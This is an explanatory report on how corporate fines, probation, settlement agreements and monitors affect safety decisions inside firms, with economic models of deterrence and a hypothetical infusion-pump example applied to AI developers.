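# How fines, monitors and probation change decisions inside firms, and what this means for AI developers

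## Fines, monitors and probation, and the decisions they are meant to change

Corporate sanctions are penalties and orders that courts, prosecutors and regulators impose on a company itself rather than on its employees. A state cannot imprison a company, but it can take its money, forbid it to do certain things, order it to reorganise, or appoint an outsider to watch it. These sanctions are meant both to punish the company and to change what it does next. Changing its behaviour is harder, because a company acts only through its staff. American federal law, the main focus of this report, starts from the same point. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal guidelines that judges consult when they sentence companies, states that an organisation is generally liable for its agents' crimes and that its sentence should give it reasons to prevent,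 detect and report crime from within.

This general law applies to companies that develop AI, and newer AI statutes add further monetary penalties. Whether any of these sanctions makes a product safer depends on how it affects particular decisions inside the firm.

### One safety decision

A safety decision is a choice to test, delay, restrict, stop or release a system, given the harm it might cause. Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals is three weeks from shipping a software update. An engineer finds that the low-battery alarm sometimes fails to sound, and she files a report. Her manager estimates that tracing the fault would take six weeks. His bonus depends partly on the launch date, and the two people who could trace the fault are busy on another product. He also grades fault reports, and only those graded "major" go to the release meeting. He grades this one "minor".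 The executive who approves releases sees a summary with no open major faults and approves the update. An AI developer faces the same kind of choice when a test finds dangerous behaviour shortly before a model's release.

Nobody in this story set out to break the law. A sanction that is to produce a different decision next time has four things to work on:

- Pay: what the manager and the executive gain or lose, in bonuses, promotion or discipline, by shipping on time or by holding back.
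- Budgets and staff: whether anyone has the hours, equipment and skill to trace the fault.
- The flow of information: whether the engineer dares to report, and whether her report reaches the executive in a form that shows the danger.
- The authority to stop work: who can hold the release, and whether that person can do so without the consent of someone with a deadline to meet.

All four have some basis in the sentencing guidelines. To count as effective, a compliance programme (a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crime) must include incentives and discipline, adequate resources, a channel for reporting without fear of retaliation, and a responsible official with "appropriate authority" and direct access to the board. But the guidelines concern criminal conduct, so a company could satisfy them and still have nobody who can halt a lawful but dangerous release.

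The manager's grading of reports is a routine, a repeated way of working in a firm. Other routines include how staff handle an alert or approve a release. Routines matter because they outlast the people who follow them. If the pump maker dismisses the manager but keeps the grading system, his successor will have the same deadline and the same power to keep a fault out of the meeting.

### Fines and disgorgement

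A fine is money a company pays to the state as punishment. Criminal courts impose fines after a conviction or guilty plea. Regulators and civil courts impose civil penalties, which companies pay in much the same way, so this report uses "fine" for both. Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit from unlawful conduct. On its own, it leaves the company about where it would have been if it had obeyed the law.

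Under the federal guidelines, a judge setting a company's criminal fine starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three figures: an amount from a table ($8,500 to $150 million, depending on the seriousness of the offence), the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, both based on a culpability score, to get the range for the fine. The score rises if the company took part in or tolerated the crime, has a record, violated an order or obstructed justice. It falls if the company had an effective compliance programme, or if it reported itself, cooperated or accepted responsibility. The judge chooses a figure within the range and adds any gain the company has not already given up through restitution or repairs.

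"Gain" includes money saved. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the example of a supplier that defrauds a defence buyer over product testing, whose gain is the money it saved by not testing as required. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a pump maker that sold its product on a false claim of testing. The formula does not apply to environmental crimes, for which judges set fines under the general sentencing statutes. In fiscal year 2025, according to the commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, environmental crimes made up 37% of cases, and judges used the formula for only 36 of the 110 organisations they sentenced.

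The typical convicted company in the same data is much smaller than the ones in the headlines. Two-thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and 7% had publicly traded shares. Judges fined 71% of the convicted companies. The median fine was $500,000 and the average about $38 million, so a few very large fines account for most of the money. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Eight Sentencing Components for Sentenced Organizations* records that 23 of the 110 had their fines reduced because they could not pay in full.

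A fine is normally due at once, though a judge may allow instalments and put the company on probation to protect the payments. Once the company has paid, it owes nothing further and does not have to change the manager's bonus, the test team, the grading of reports or the power to halt a release. Those change only if executives or directors want to avoid another fine and know which of the four to alter. Lawyers and economists call the effect on the punished company specific deterrence, and the effect on other companies that learn of the punishment general deterrence. A fine could fail to deter the pump maker but still deter others, for instance if a rival reads about the case and stops letting its own launch managers grade faults.

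### Injunctions, probation and settlement agreements

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, usually in a civil case. It lasts until a date the judge sets or until the court lifts it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court and risks further penalties. This is the most direct way to affect the authority to stop work, since a judge can forbid the pump maker to ship until the alarm passes a test. Some injunctions also reorganise an institution under a judge's supervision. Garrett (2007), in *Structural Reform Prosecution*, traces that practice to American lawsuits of the 1960s and 1970s over prisons, mental hospitals and segregated schools, in which courts went beyond cease-and-desist orders and oversaw the institutions for as long as reform took.

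Probation is a judge's supervision of a company after a criminal conviction. For a felony, it lasts one to five years under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines. The judge must impose it in several situations, including when a company with 50 or more employees has no effective compliance programme, when the company has repeated similar misconduct within five years, when the sentence includes no fine, or when probation is needed to bring about changes inside the company that make further crime less likely. Every company on probation must not commit another crime. The judge can also order the company to submit a compliance programme with a timetable, report on its progress, allow unannounced examinations of its books, let a probation officer or court-appointed expert question its staff, and publicise its conviction at its own expense.

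If the company breaks a condition, the judge may lengthen the probation, tighten its terms, or revoke it and resentence the company. For repeated violations, the guidelines allow for the court to appoint a master or trustee to make sure the company obeys. In principle, probation can affect all four parts of the pump maker's decision. Judges use that power sparingly. In fiscal 2025 they put 76% of sentenced organisations on probation but ordered only 16% to develop a compliance programme.

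Many large companies never reach sentencing because they sign a settlement agreement, under which prosecutors hold back or drop charges if the company meets set conditions for a set time. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford 2008), a memorandum by the then acting deputy attorney general, distinguishes two forms. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors typically file a formal charge and lodge the agreement with a court. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the parties keep the agreement themselves. A single case can involve both. The Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* describes how three foreign units of the computer maker HP settled a bribery investigation: the Mexican unit got a non-prosecution agreement, the Polish unit got a deferred prosecution agreement, and the Russian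 unit pleaded guilty. Together they paid $77 million in criminal penalties, with another $31 million in disgorgement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator.

The company usually pays a fine, admits what it did and promises reforms. If it keeps to the terms, prosecutors generally drop any charges after two or three years, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a critical account by an advocacy group. Such a deal appeals to both sides because a conviction can ruin a company, along with employees and shareholders who had no part in the crime. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to close its private tax practice, cooperate in the investigation of its former employees and accept a monitor for three years. Other terms have had little to do with the offence. Garrett describes a New York racing operator that agreed in 2003 to install slot machines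 because state officials wanted the revenue for schools.

Breaching an agreement has different consequences from violating probation. Prosecutors alone decide whether the company has breached the agreement, typically without court review, and can prosecute if they find that it has. Some companies now avoid even an agreement. Under a policy that the Department of Justice adopted in March 2026 for all criminal cases except antitrust, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses its misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

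### Monitors

A monitor is an outsider whom a settlement, sentence or order places in a company to check its reform and report to the authority. Monitors are often lawyers, though Morford thought accountants, engineers or scientists might suit some cases better. The monitor works for neither the company nor the authority. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the current rules for the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The company nominates three to five candidates, prosecutors interview them, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. The company pays for the monitor, within a cap on hourly rates and a budget that the Criminal Division approves. The company, monitor and prosecutors must meet together at least twice a year. Prosecutors can extend the monitor's term if the company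 has not met its obligations, or end it early if the monitor is no longer needed.

At the pump maker, a monitor could read the fault log, ask why the alarm report was graded "minor", and recommend that someone with no launch deadline do the grading. The monitor could not stop the shipment. The company may reject a recommendation, but prosecutors then learn of the refusal and the reasons for it, and may hold it against the company when they judge whether it has kept the agreement. A monitor's influence therefore comes from passing on information, both inside the firm and outside it. Under the 2008 memorandum, a monitor who finds new misconduct has a reason to report it directly to the government, and not to the company, if it endangers public health or safety.

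Monitors are limited in scope, since their duties should be no broader than the risk that the same misconduct recurs. If the pump maker had settled a case about bribes to hospital buyers, its monitor would have little reason to open the fault log. Outsiders can seldom check the monitor's work. Garrett told the Daily Journal that it was "entirely a black box", since monitors do not report to a court and the public sees none of what they write. Prosecutors also appoint fewer monitors than they might. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the 2026 policy continues a move away from them.

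### Cosmetic compliance and the trouble with counting violations

Probation, settlement agreements and monitors all rely heavily on compliance programmes, but a programme can amount to cosmetic compliance, meaning policies, training and offices that satisfy an authority without changing decisions. The pump maker might adopt a safety charter, train every engineer in it and appoint a chief safety officer, while the manager goes on grading his own faults. Companies have an incentive to comply cosmetically because a programme that prosecutors judge to be good can bring a smaller fine or spare the company a monitor. Prosecutors consider how good the programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is when they decide on charges, as the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) explains. Training records are easier to show them than a delayed release,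 and the delay costs the company money. In their memoranda, Morford warns that a well-designed programme will not reduce reoffending if the company fails to put it into practice, and Galeotti tells prosecutors to ask whether the company has tested its controls.

Counting violations looks like the obvious way to tell real reform from cosmetic reform, but a violation enters the record only if somebody detects it and somebody then reports it. The number on record is the number of actual violations, multiplied by the share that anyone detects, multiplied by the share of those that anyone reports. Some invented figures show what this does to comparisons:

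| | Actual violations | Share detected | Share of those reported | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sanction | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Conduct improves | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Detection weakens | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Staff report less | 100 | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| Conduct, detection and reporting all improve | 60 | 80% | 75% | 36 |

Three quite different firms halve their recorded violations, but only one of them behaves better. The firm in the last row has cut its actual violations by 40%, yet its record looks far worse than before. This makes it hard to judge sanctions by recorded violations, because a good monitor should raise detection and reporting, while employees may learn from a heavy fine that written reports are dangerous to keep.

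National figures have the same defect, and they also depend on prosecutors' choices. The number of organisations sentenced in federal courts fell from 113 in fiscal 2023 to 80 in 2024, then rose to 110 in 2025. Corporate conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, and the count omits settlement agreements. Of the 36 organisations to which courts applied the fine formula in 2025, only one had an effective compliance programme. Effective programmes may be rare, or companies that have them may seldom be sentenced.

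The government has struggled with this as well. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reviewed 152 settlement agreements from 1993 to 2009 and found that the Justice Department had no measure of whether they worked. GAO suggested tracking whether the company offended again and whether it carried out the agreement's terms. But repeat offences can go undetected, and a company with a purely cosmetic programme might well carry out the terms. The department's first annual report, in 2010, counted how many agreements had ended successfully and unsuccessfully.

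The kind of evidence limits what a study can show. An experiment that assigns inspections or penalties at random can show that the sanction caused a difference, though usually for modest stakes and over a short time. Statistical studies of fines cover real penalties across many firms, but they mostly depend on recorded violations, and regulators do not choose their targets at random. Selection is a bigger problem in statistical studies of monitors, because prosecutors are supposed to appoint monitors where compliance is weak. Monitored companies may therefore do worse afterwards than unmonitored ones even if every monitor helped. Interviews, surveys and internal records come closest to measuring the four things directly, since a researcher can ask who lost a bonus or who can now stop a release. But they cover few firms, and the people who answer have reasons to speak well of reform. The long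 public record of a single supervised company can show the sequence of orders, reforms and new failures, but there is no matching unsupervised company to compare it with.

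## Economic models of how a firm responds to a fine

The usual economic account of deterrence treats a firm as a single decision-maker that compares what an offence would bring in with what it is likely to cost. It goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. For a firm that cares only about money, this becomes a condition that a fine must meet in order to deter:

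chance of detection × fine > gain from the offence

"Detection" here covers everything that has to happen before the firm pays, so an offence that inspectors find but prosecutors cannot prove counts as undetected. Suppose an offence would earn a firm $50 million and has a 20% chance of detection. A $50 million fine would have an expected cost of only $10 million, because the firm would pay it one time in five. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the offence unprofitable on average. Disgorgement falls short for the same reason. A firm that has to hand back the $50 million one time in five still gains $40 million on average.

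By this reasoning, a state that cannot afford more inspectors can compensate with larger fines. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of punishment had more effect than its severity.

### The deterrence trap

Now suppose that the firm in the example is worth $200 million, including the gain, so it cannot pay a $250 million fine. Even if the state would take everything the firm has, a 20% chance of detection makes the expected cost only $40 million, and the offence is still profitable. Doubling the nominal fine would not change this. The law professor John Coffee named this problem the "deterrence trap". *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a firm with $10 million that stands to gain $1 million from a crime. Once the chance of detection drops below 10%, no fine the firm can pay will deter it. Nor can a court threaten a company with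 prison, as it can a person who has no money.

The trap matters more often when more offences go undetected, and Coffee thought that economists underestimated how many do because they focused on price-fixing. Price-fixing involves many firms and many employees who know about it, and it becomes harder to sustain whenever a new competitor enters the market. Safety and environmental offences can stay inside one firm. The customer who buys an unsafe product may never learn of the danger, and the staff responsible can tell themselves that they made a judgement call. The pump maker's manager may have seen his decision to grade an alarm fault "minor" in this way. If he does not think he is breaking a rule, he will put his chance of punishment close to zero, so even a large fine will not deter him.

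A legal maximum on fines has the same effect as a firm's lack of money. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to more than 80 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a wildfire in 2018. *When "Good" Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* (Harrison, 2025) reports that PG&E paid the highest penalty available, $3.4 million in total. Any AI statute that caps penalties well below what a developer can earn from a release would have the same effect.

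Officials often fine a firm even less than it could pay. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* (Atkinson, 2023) reports that in federal sentencing data for 2002 to 2020, 20.6% of solvent firms and 54.2% of financially distressed ones had their fines explicitly reduced for inability to pay. Atkinson thinks many such reductions are mistakes. When the chipmaker Hynix pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2005, the sentencing guidelines called for a fine of between $268 million and $537 million. Prosecutors settled for $185 million over five years without interest, arguing that a larger fine would endanger the company. Hynix's debts falling due exceeded its cash and short-term investments by $765 million, but its shares were worth about $2 billion, and Atkinson sees no reason why it could not have borrowed. He accepts that a fine can endanger a firm. The homebuilder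 Beazer Homes got a $50 million penalty in 2009, when its shares were worth $71 million and it employed about 15,000 people.

Leniency towards firms in debt gives them a reason to borrow. In a summary of his later work, Atkinson argues that firms can foresee the official's dilemma and take on more debt so that a large fine would do more damage to bystanders. For example, a hypothetical firm with $300 million in assets and no debt could pay the $250 million fine. If it borrows $200 million and distributes the cash to its shareholders, a fine can take only $100 million before the firm becomes insolvent. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is now $20 million, against a gain of $50 million, and an official who insists on the full fine would close the firm, harming employees who did nothing wrong.

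Coffee proposed the equity fine, which Atkinson also favours. The firm pays in newly issued shares, so the existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller proportion of the company, and the cash stays in the business. This removes the official's main reason for leniency, but the fine still has a ceiling. In the example, the shareholders have already taken out $200 million, so a fine in shares can reach only the $100 million they left in the firm.

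### Why a fine can discourage internal policing

Becker's condition leaves out the people inside the firm. In standard models of corporate crime, according to Werle's *Prosecuting Corporate Crime When Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, the government tries to control the firm while the firm tries to control employees whom it cannot fully observe and who may break the law for their own benefit. The firm is therefore partly an offender and partly an enforcer. It can audit, investigate complaints and keep records, and is usually better placed to do so than any inspector.

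In 1994 the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a fine on the firm may discourage exactly this work. As Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, summarises the objection, harsh penalties are likely to reduce monitoring and spending on compliance, in part because discovering and reporting a crime becomes so expensive. The figures in this table are invented to show how:

| | Violations | Chance of detection | Fine for each | Expected fines |
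|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal policing | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Policing, full fine | 4 | 40% | 100 | 160 |
| Policing, fine halved | 4 | 40% | 50 | 80 |

Policing prevents six violations out of ten, as the state wants, but it also uncovers more of the remaining four and leaves written records that prosecutors can use. The firm's expected fines therefore rise from 100 to 160, not counting the cost of auditors. Whenever policing multiplies the chance of detection by more than it divides the number of violations, the firm does better by not policing. A heavier fine strengthens this incentive. If the fine doubles to 200 per violation, the firm expects to pay 320 with policing and 200 without it, so the difference grows from 60 to 120.

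In 1997, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed solving this problem by lowering fines for firms that police themselves and report what they find. In the example, if policing costs the firm 20, lowering the fine to 50 brings its expected fines to 80. Its total cost is then 100, the same as if it did nothing, so any fine below 50 makes policing the better choice. The culpability score in the federal sentencing guidelines works the same way.

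The firm responds to the difference between the two fines, and the state could create the same difference without a discount. It could keep the fine at 100 for firms that police and raise it above 180 for firms that do not. Violations would then never become cheaper. But a state in the deterrence trap cannot raise the higher fine, so a discount may be the only way it can use fines to reward policing.

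The remedy also depends on who can get the discount. In *Trumping Recidivism*, Oded (2018) examined a Justice Department policy that rewarded companies for reporting foreign bribery but excluded repeat offenders, and called that exclusion the policy's major shortcoming. By Arlen's logic, a repeat offender that finds a new bribe is back in the second row of the table, where it pays the full fine for what its own policing uncovered. Coffee makes nearly the opposite complaint. He says that companies rarely report themselves despite the incentives, and that courts give generous credit to compliance programmes that have failed. He thinks leniency should go only to conduct that itself produces deterrence, such as reporting an offence and handing over the people responsible.

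### How boards can weaken a fine through pay

A different objection starts from how the firm itself reacts to a fine. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025; revised May 2026) is a working paper by two finance professors and a law professor. It assumes that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable, then examines how a board that serves only its shareholders would set a manager's pay. The paper's numerical example uses abstract units, and the dollar figures below count each unit as $100 million for illustration.

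The firm in the model has two activities, one that benefits society on balance and one that harms it, and the manager divides the firm's limited capacity between them. Both have diminishing returns. If *b* is the share of capacity that goes to the beneficial activity and *h* the share that goes to the harmful one, then, in millions of dollars,

profit = 400√*b* + 300√*h*, with *b* + *h* no greater than 1

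harm to outsiders = 1,500√*h*

A firm that did only the beneficial activity would earn $400 million. With no fine, the most profitable split is 64% to the beneficial activity and 36% to the harmful one. That split earns the firm $500 million and causes $900 million of harm.

The manager dislikes effort, so on a fixed salary he would do nothing. The board therefore gives him 0.4% of the profit, or $2 million, which is just enough to make him use the whole capacity in the most profitable way. Because his share is of total profit, it also rewards him for the harmful activity, even though his contract does not mention it. The contract could not do so, because no court would enforce a promise to pay for lawbreaking.

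Now the state fines the firm about 13% of its profit from the harmful activity, with detection assumed to be certain for the moment. If the board leaves the contract alone, the manager cuts the harmful activity from 36% of capacity to just over a quarter, and harm falls below $800 million. But his effort now earns him less, so he leaves some capacity idle. The board raises his share to 0.42%, he returns to full effort, and part of the harmful activity resumes, raising harm to $817 million. The raise undoes about a third of the fine's effect, and a board could grant it simply because its manager was working less.

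This is a modest result, and it does not make fines on firms pointless. Harm is still lower than it was without the fine, and a fine that took the whole profit from the harmful activity would end it. The more surprising results concern the way the state designs a fine that is too small:

- *A stricter limit can increase harm.* Let the state charge a flat $25 million whenever the harmful activity exceeds a set share of capacity. With the limit at 20%, the firm earns $492 million by obeying and $475 million by ignoring the limit and paying, so it obeys, and harm is about $670 million. With the limit at 5%, obeying would bring in only $457 million. The firm pays the fine and returns to 36% and $900 million of harm.
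- *A safer method can increase harm.* Let the fine equal 15% of the harm done, and let the firm find a free way to make the activity 20% less harmful. It adopts the method, because its fines fall. But the activity has become more profitable, so the firm expands it, and by the model's formulas total harm rises from about $276 million to $345 million.

### Fines on the manager

If a fine on the firm is too small, the state might fine the person who decides, though scholars have long disagreed about whether it should. Calkins recalls that the judge and economist Richard Posner was an early advocate of penalising only the corporation, arguing that it has effective ways of controlling its employees. Coffee replied in 1981 that the state has to punish both. If the firm faces no penalty, an executive may expect to lose more by refusing an illegal instruction than by obeying it.

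In the model, a fine on the manager initially has a large advantage over a fine on the firm, because he bears the whole of a personal fine but only 0.4% of the firm's. If he faces a personal fine of $4 million, twice his pay, for letting the harmful activity exceed 5% of capacity, he complies immediately under his old contract.

The board could try to restore the manager's willingness to break the limit by giving him shares. Breaking it would raise the firm's profit from $457 million to $500 million, and he would do it only if his portion of the extra $43 million covered his $4 million fine. A stake of about 9.3% would leave him with $42.5 million whether he broke the limit or obeyed it, and any larger stake would outweigh the fine. But the shares would entitle him to 9.3% of all the firm's profit, not just the extra, at a cost to the other shareholders of about $44 million, slightly more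 than the misconduct brings in. A board that did this calculation would leave his contract unchanged, and the fine would deter him.

Promising to pay the manager's fine costs the firm only $4 million. If the firm pays his fines itself (indemnification) or has an insurer pay them, he acts as if there were none, and the state has in effect imposed a small fine on the firm. Admati and colleagues therefore expect boards to prefer covering the fines to changing the manager's stake. Such cover is routine. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law allows. Delaware forbids cover for deliberate crimes, but the exclusion applies only after a final judgment that can't be appealed, and few cases get that far. Former PG&E executives and directors settled a civil suit for $117 million, and insurers paid all of it.

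Banning firms from covering managers' fines would make those fines more effective, but it would also leave innocent managers unprotected if the government sometimes pursues them. Admati and colleagues cite earlier modelling that finds indemnification can be beneficial in that case. Prison is harder to insure against, and they regard criminal liability for leaders as perhaps the most powerful deterrent, though they concede that prosecutors seldom convict executives of large companies. A firm can also make criminal charges against its executives less likely. Volkswagen paid €9 million to settle charges against two executives over its emissions fraud.

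### Discounts for compliance and self-reporting

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy can weaken deterrence if the firm wants the misconduct to continue. In the earlier example, the offence gains the firm $50 million and has a 20% chance of detection, so it only breaks even if the firm can pay the full $250 million fine. If the state offers a discount to firms that adopt a compliance programme, and the programme would double the chance of detection to 40%, a firm that considers only profit will accept if its expected fine falls. The discounted fine must therefore be below $125 million. At $120 million, the expected fine is $48 million, and the offence now yields an expected profit of $2 million. If the discount were too small to lower the expected fine, the firm would turn the programme down.

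For a single opportunity to offend, the model therefore has a stark answer: a discount for a voluntary programme either changes nothing or increases harm. Misconduct that continues over time is more complicated, because earlier detection ends it sooner. Admati and colleagues give the firm a 40% chance of detection in each period. A compliance programme can raise that chance, and every five percentage points earn a 10% discount, up to 40%. When the authorities detect the misconduct, the firm pays a fine based on all the profit it has made from it so far, and it has to stop. The table shows expected harm, again at $100 million to the unit:

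| Share of misconduct profit that the full fine takes | No programme | Voluntary programme with a 40% discount | Compulsory programme, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | $712m | $866m | $512m |
| One-third | $1,313m | $1,085m | $943m |
| One-sixth | $1,555m | Firm declines | $1,118m |

In the top row, the programme cuts the expected duration of the misconduct by a third, from 2.5 periods to 1.67. But the discount makes each period so much more profitable that the harmful activity almost triples, and total harm rises. In the middle row, the original fine was so weak that the firm was already doing a great deal of harm. The discount adds comparatively little to that, and the shorter duration reduces total harm by more. The compulsory programme and a higher fine with no programme both do better in every row.

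Discounts for self-reporting work in a similar way. At the start of any period, the firm can confess for a reduced fine or stay silent and risk paying in full. When the full fine takes two-thirds of the profit, a 50% discount for confessing raises expected harm from $791 million to $922 million, and a 90% discount raises it to $1,164 million. This happens because the firm expects to earn more by staying silent for one more period than by confessing at the first opportunity, which would reduce harm. With lower fines, the discounts reduce harm slightly. Pfleiderer told Harrison to imagine a tax office that let cheats confess and pay less than the tax they had owed. The office would learn of more cases, but more people would cheat.

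American policy has moved towards large discounts for firms that report themselves. Under the Justice Department's 2026 policy, prosecutors decline to charge most companies that disclose and repair their misconduct. Admati and colleagues point to a similar policy from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, whose district includes Wall Street. A firm that reports its own fraud there can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture altogether, even if senior leaders took part or the press had already exposed it, provided that it makes "reasonable best efforts" to compensate victims. The incentive to report depends heavily on how much compensation that requires. In the model, harm is five times the profit from misconduct, so a firm that compensated everyone in full would lose heavily by confessing, while one that compensated only a few victims might keep most of its gain.

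### Which assumptions decide whether discounts help

The two views differ mainly on what a compliance programme does. In the policing example, the programme prevents six violations out of ten, and the firm accepts it if the fine is cut to just under 50. Even with this discount, each remaining violation carries an expected fine of almost 20 (a 40% chance of a fine just under 50), about twice what it was before. In the model of Admati and colleagues, a programme only raises the chance of detection, and the firm still decides how much harm to do. The firm therefore accepts a programme only when the discount makes misconduct more profitable overall.

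The underlying disagreement is about who profits from the offence. Arlen's argument fits an employee who breaks the rules for his own benefit, or to meet a target, in a firm that would rather he did not. Suppose instead that each violation in the policing example earns the firm an amount *g*. Without policing, the firm makes 10*g* − 100. If it polices, at a cost of 20, and the state waives its fines entirely, it makes 4*g* − 20. Policing is the better choice only if *g* is below about 13. Above that, even the full waiver will not induce the firm to give up six profitable violations, though it may well set up a programme that prevents none of them. If the full fine is 300 instead of 100, the threshold rises to about 47.

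So a discount that secures real policing works best when the full fine is high, because the firm then has a larger fine to avoid. But Admati and colleagues find that discounts do the most damage in that case. Each result follows from its model's assumptions, so an official choosing a discount has to judge, from incomplete evidence, which kind of firm she is dealing with. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate by Atkinson that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act remain profitable after the fines. Coffee finds it easy to name cases in which the gain far exceeded the penalty, but concedes that the evidence is not conclusive, mainly because nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

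The effect of a compliance programme also depends on whether anyone can check it. Both arguments for a discount, that policing lowers violations and that it brings earlier detection, assume that the policing is genuine. If compliance is cosmetic, the firm gets the discount but is no more likely to be caught, and Admati and colleagues conclude that harm will almost certainly rise. This supports Coffee's demand that leniency should depend on a firm's conduct and not its paperwork. A firm's report of an offence that prosecutors did not know about is easier to verify than a training programme. The compulsory programme that does so well in the table needs checking just as much, because the model assumes that the firm carries it out.

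The model also omits some considerations that favour discounts. It ignores the cost of enforcement, although the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had earlier shown that self-reporting can be worthwhile because it saves the state money. Its advice to raise fines runs into the deterrence trap. The paper's proposal for fines paid in shares would ease only the concern about harm to bystanders and would not raise the ceiling on fines. Early reporting can also be very valuable when a product stays on the market. If the pump maker reports its silent alarm a year before anyone else would have noticed, hospitals get a year's warning. A discount does harm in that case only if expecting it made the company more willing to ship the update.

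The pump maker, however, is hard to explain with either theory. Admati and colleagues model a single manager who receives a share of the profit, and they acknowledge that large corporations have many layers of decision-makers and complex flows of information. At the pump maker, neither the manager who graded the fault nor the executive who approved the release compared a gain with an expected fine. A board that wanted to obey the law could have left the manager's launch bonus and the grading system in place without knowing their effects.

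## Theories of when ordered reform works better than a fine

The pump maker's board would not have learned from a fine what its grading system was doing. The law professor Christopher Stone made a similar complaint about corporate law in general in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He argued that lawmakers put a price on harm and leave the company to reorganize itself to avoid paying. Whether it does so depends on what its staff write down, who reads it and who can object, and a fine changes none of these directly. Stone wanted the law to change how firms work internally. It could make companies create certain posts, collect certain information and send it to people able to act on it, and it could put outside directors on the boards of companies that kept offending.

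Like Stone, employees tend to trace misconduct to the organisation itself. *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation* (Ford and Hess, 2011) cites a KPMG survey that asked more than 5,000 employees about the root cause of misconduct in their organisations. Over half named features of the organisation, such as pressure to meet targets by any means, while only a third blamed colleagues who bent the rules for their own gain. These are opinions, and employees may prefer to blame the firm rather than their colleagues.

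Under Stone's proposal, a judge may order the wrong remedy, and the company will then spend its money and attention on it. A fine lets the company pick the cheapest remedy, using knowledge that no court has.

### When a fine misses the people who decide

Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, think this difficulty is decisive for most firms. They prefer Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, which is to fine offenders much more heavily if they failed to police themselves. Every firm faces that threat in advance, whereas ordered reform binds only firms that prosecutors have already caught. Prosecutors also seldom know the industry, and they tend to give too much weight to preventing crime and too little to the cost. HSBC, which settled a money-laundering case in 2012, was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance and risk by 2014. Yet prosecutors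 routinely order reform. Arlen and Kahan counted 185 settlement agreements from 2008 to 2014, excluding antitrust, environmental and tax cases. Of these, 82% required a compliance programme and 31% required a monitor.

They allow one exception, for firms whose managers benefit personally from weak internal policing even though it costs the owners money. They call this problem "policing agency costs". Suppose, with invented figures, that weak policing earns a firm $30 million from extra sales and exposes it to $100 million in expected fines. The owners can expect to lose $70 million, so they would want better policing. But the chief executive holds only 0.5% of the shares, so his part of the loss is $350,000, and he is better off with weak policing because the extra sales bring him a $2 million bonus. Expected fines would have to pass $430 million before the loss on his shares outweighed his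 bonus.

Here the fine is large enough to make misconduct unprofitable for the owners, but the person who decides is hardly affected by it. Admati and colleagues modelled a different failure, in which the fine was so small that the owners themselves profited from misconduct.

Arlen and Kahan's example is Volkswagen, whose engineers installed software that lowered emissions only during official tests. Writing during the investigation, they noted that the company had no programme designed to catch such software and that at least one senior manager had known about it and said nothing. They inferred that top managers may have cared more about running the world's largest carmaker than about effective compliance, even though shareholders stood to lose.

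Arlen and Kahan doubt that punishing managers for poor policing would be enough to solve the problem. If a company fails to prevent bribery in one country, the blame could fall on the local compliance officers, the head of compliance, the finance chief who set the budget, the chief executive or the board. Managers who fear personal liability may also spend too much of the shareholders' money on protecting themselves. Some managers will be abroad or unable to pay.

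A general rule strict enough for firms whose managers gain from weak policing would burden many other companies. Regulators cannot easily tell from outside which firms have such managers, but prosecutors find out in the course of an investigation.

The exception also limits what prosecutors may order. A reform should either give named people a precise duty, so that directors and shareholders will blame them if the firm breaches it, or move control over policing to someone without the conflict of interest, such as an outside director or a monitor. Ordering a firm only to adopt a compliance programme that meets the sentencing guidelines does neither. Arlen and Kahan are also sceptical of orders to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman, unless the order makes the new chairman responsible for policing.

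### Which firms meet the condition

Some firms fail the test because their owners already control management. Arlen and Kahan doubt that prosecutors had good reason to order reforms at the casino company Las Vegas Sands, where the Adelson family held 53% of the shares. In the example above, a family with that stake would bear $37 million of the owners' loss and could overrule the chief executive, so a large enough fine should work on its own. A controlling owner may profit personally from the crime, but Arlen and Kahan would deal with that by prosecuting the owner.

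They also doubt the reforms that prosecutors ordered at Johnson & Johnson in 2011 over foreign bribery. The company's managers had reported the conduct and cooperated fully, unlike people who benefit from looking away. Prosecutors had concluded that the company had an effective compliance programme but had not applied it properly to subsidiaries it had bought. They still required regular anti-corruption audits of at least five high-risk operating companies, among other reforms.

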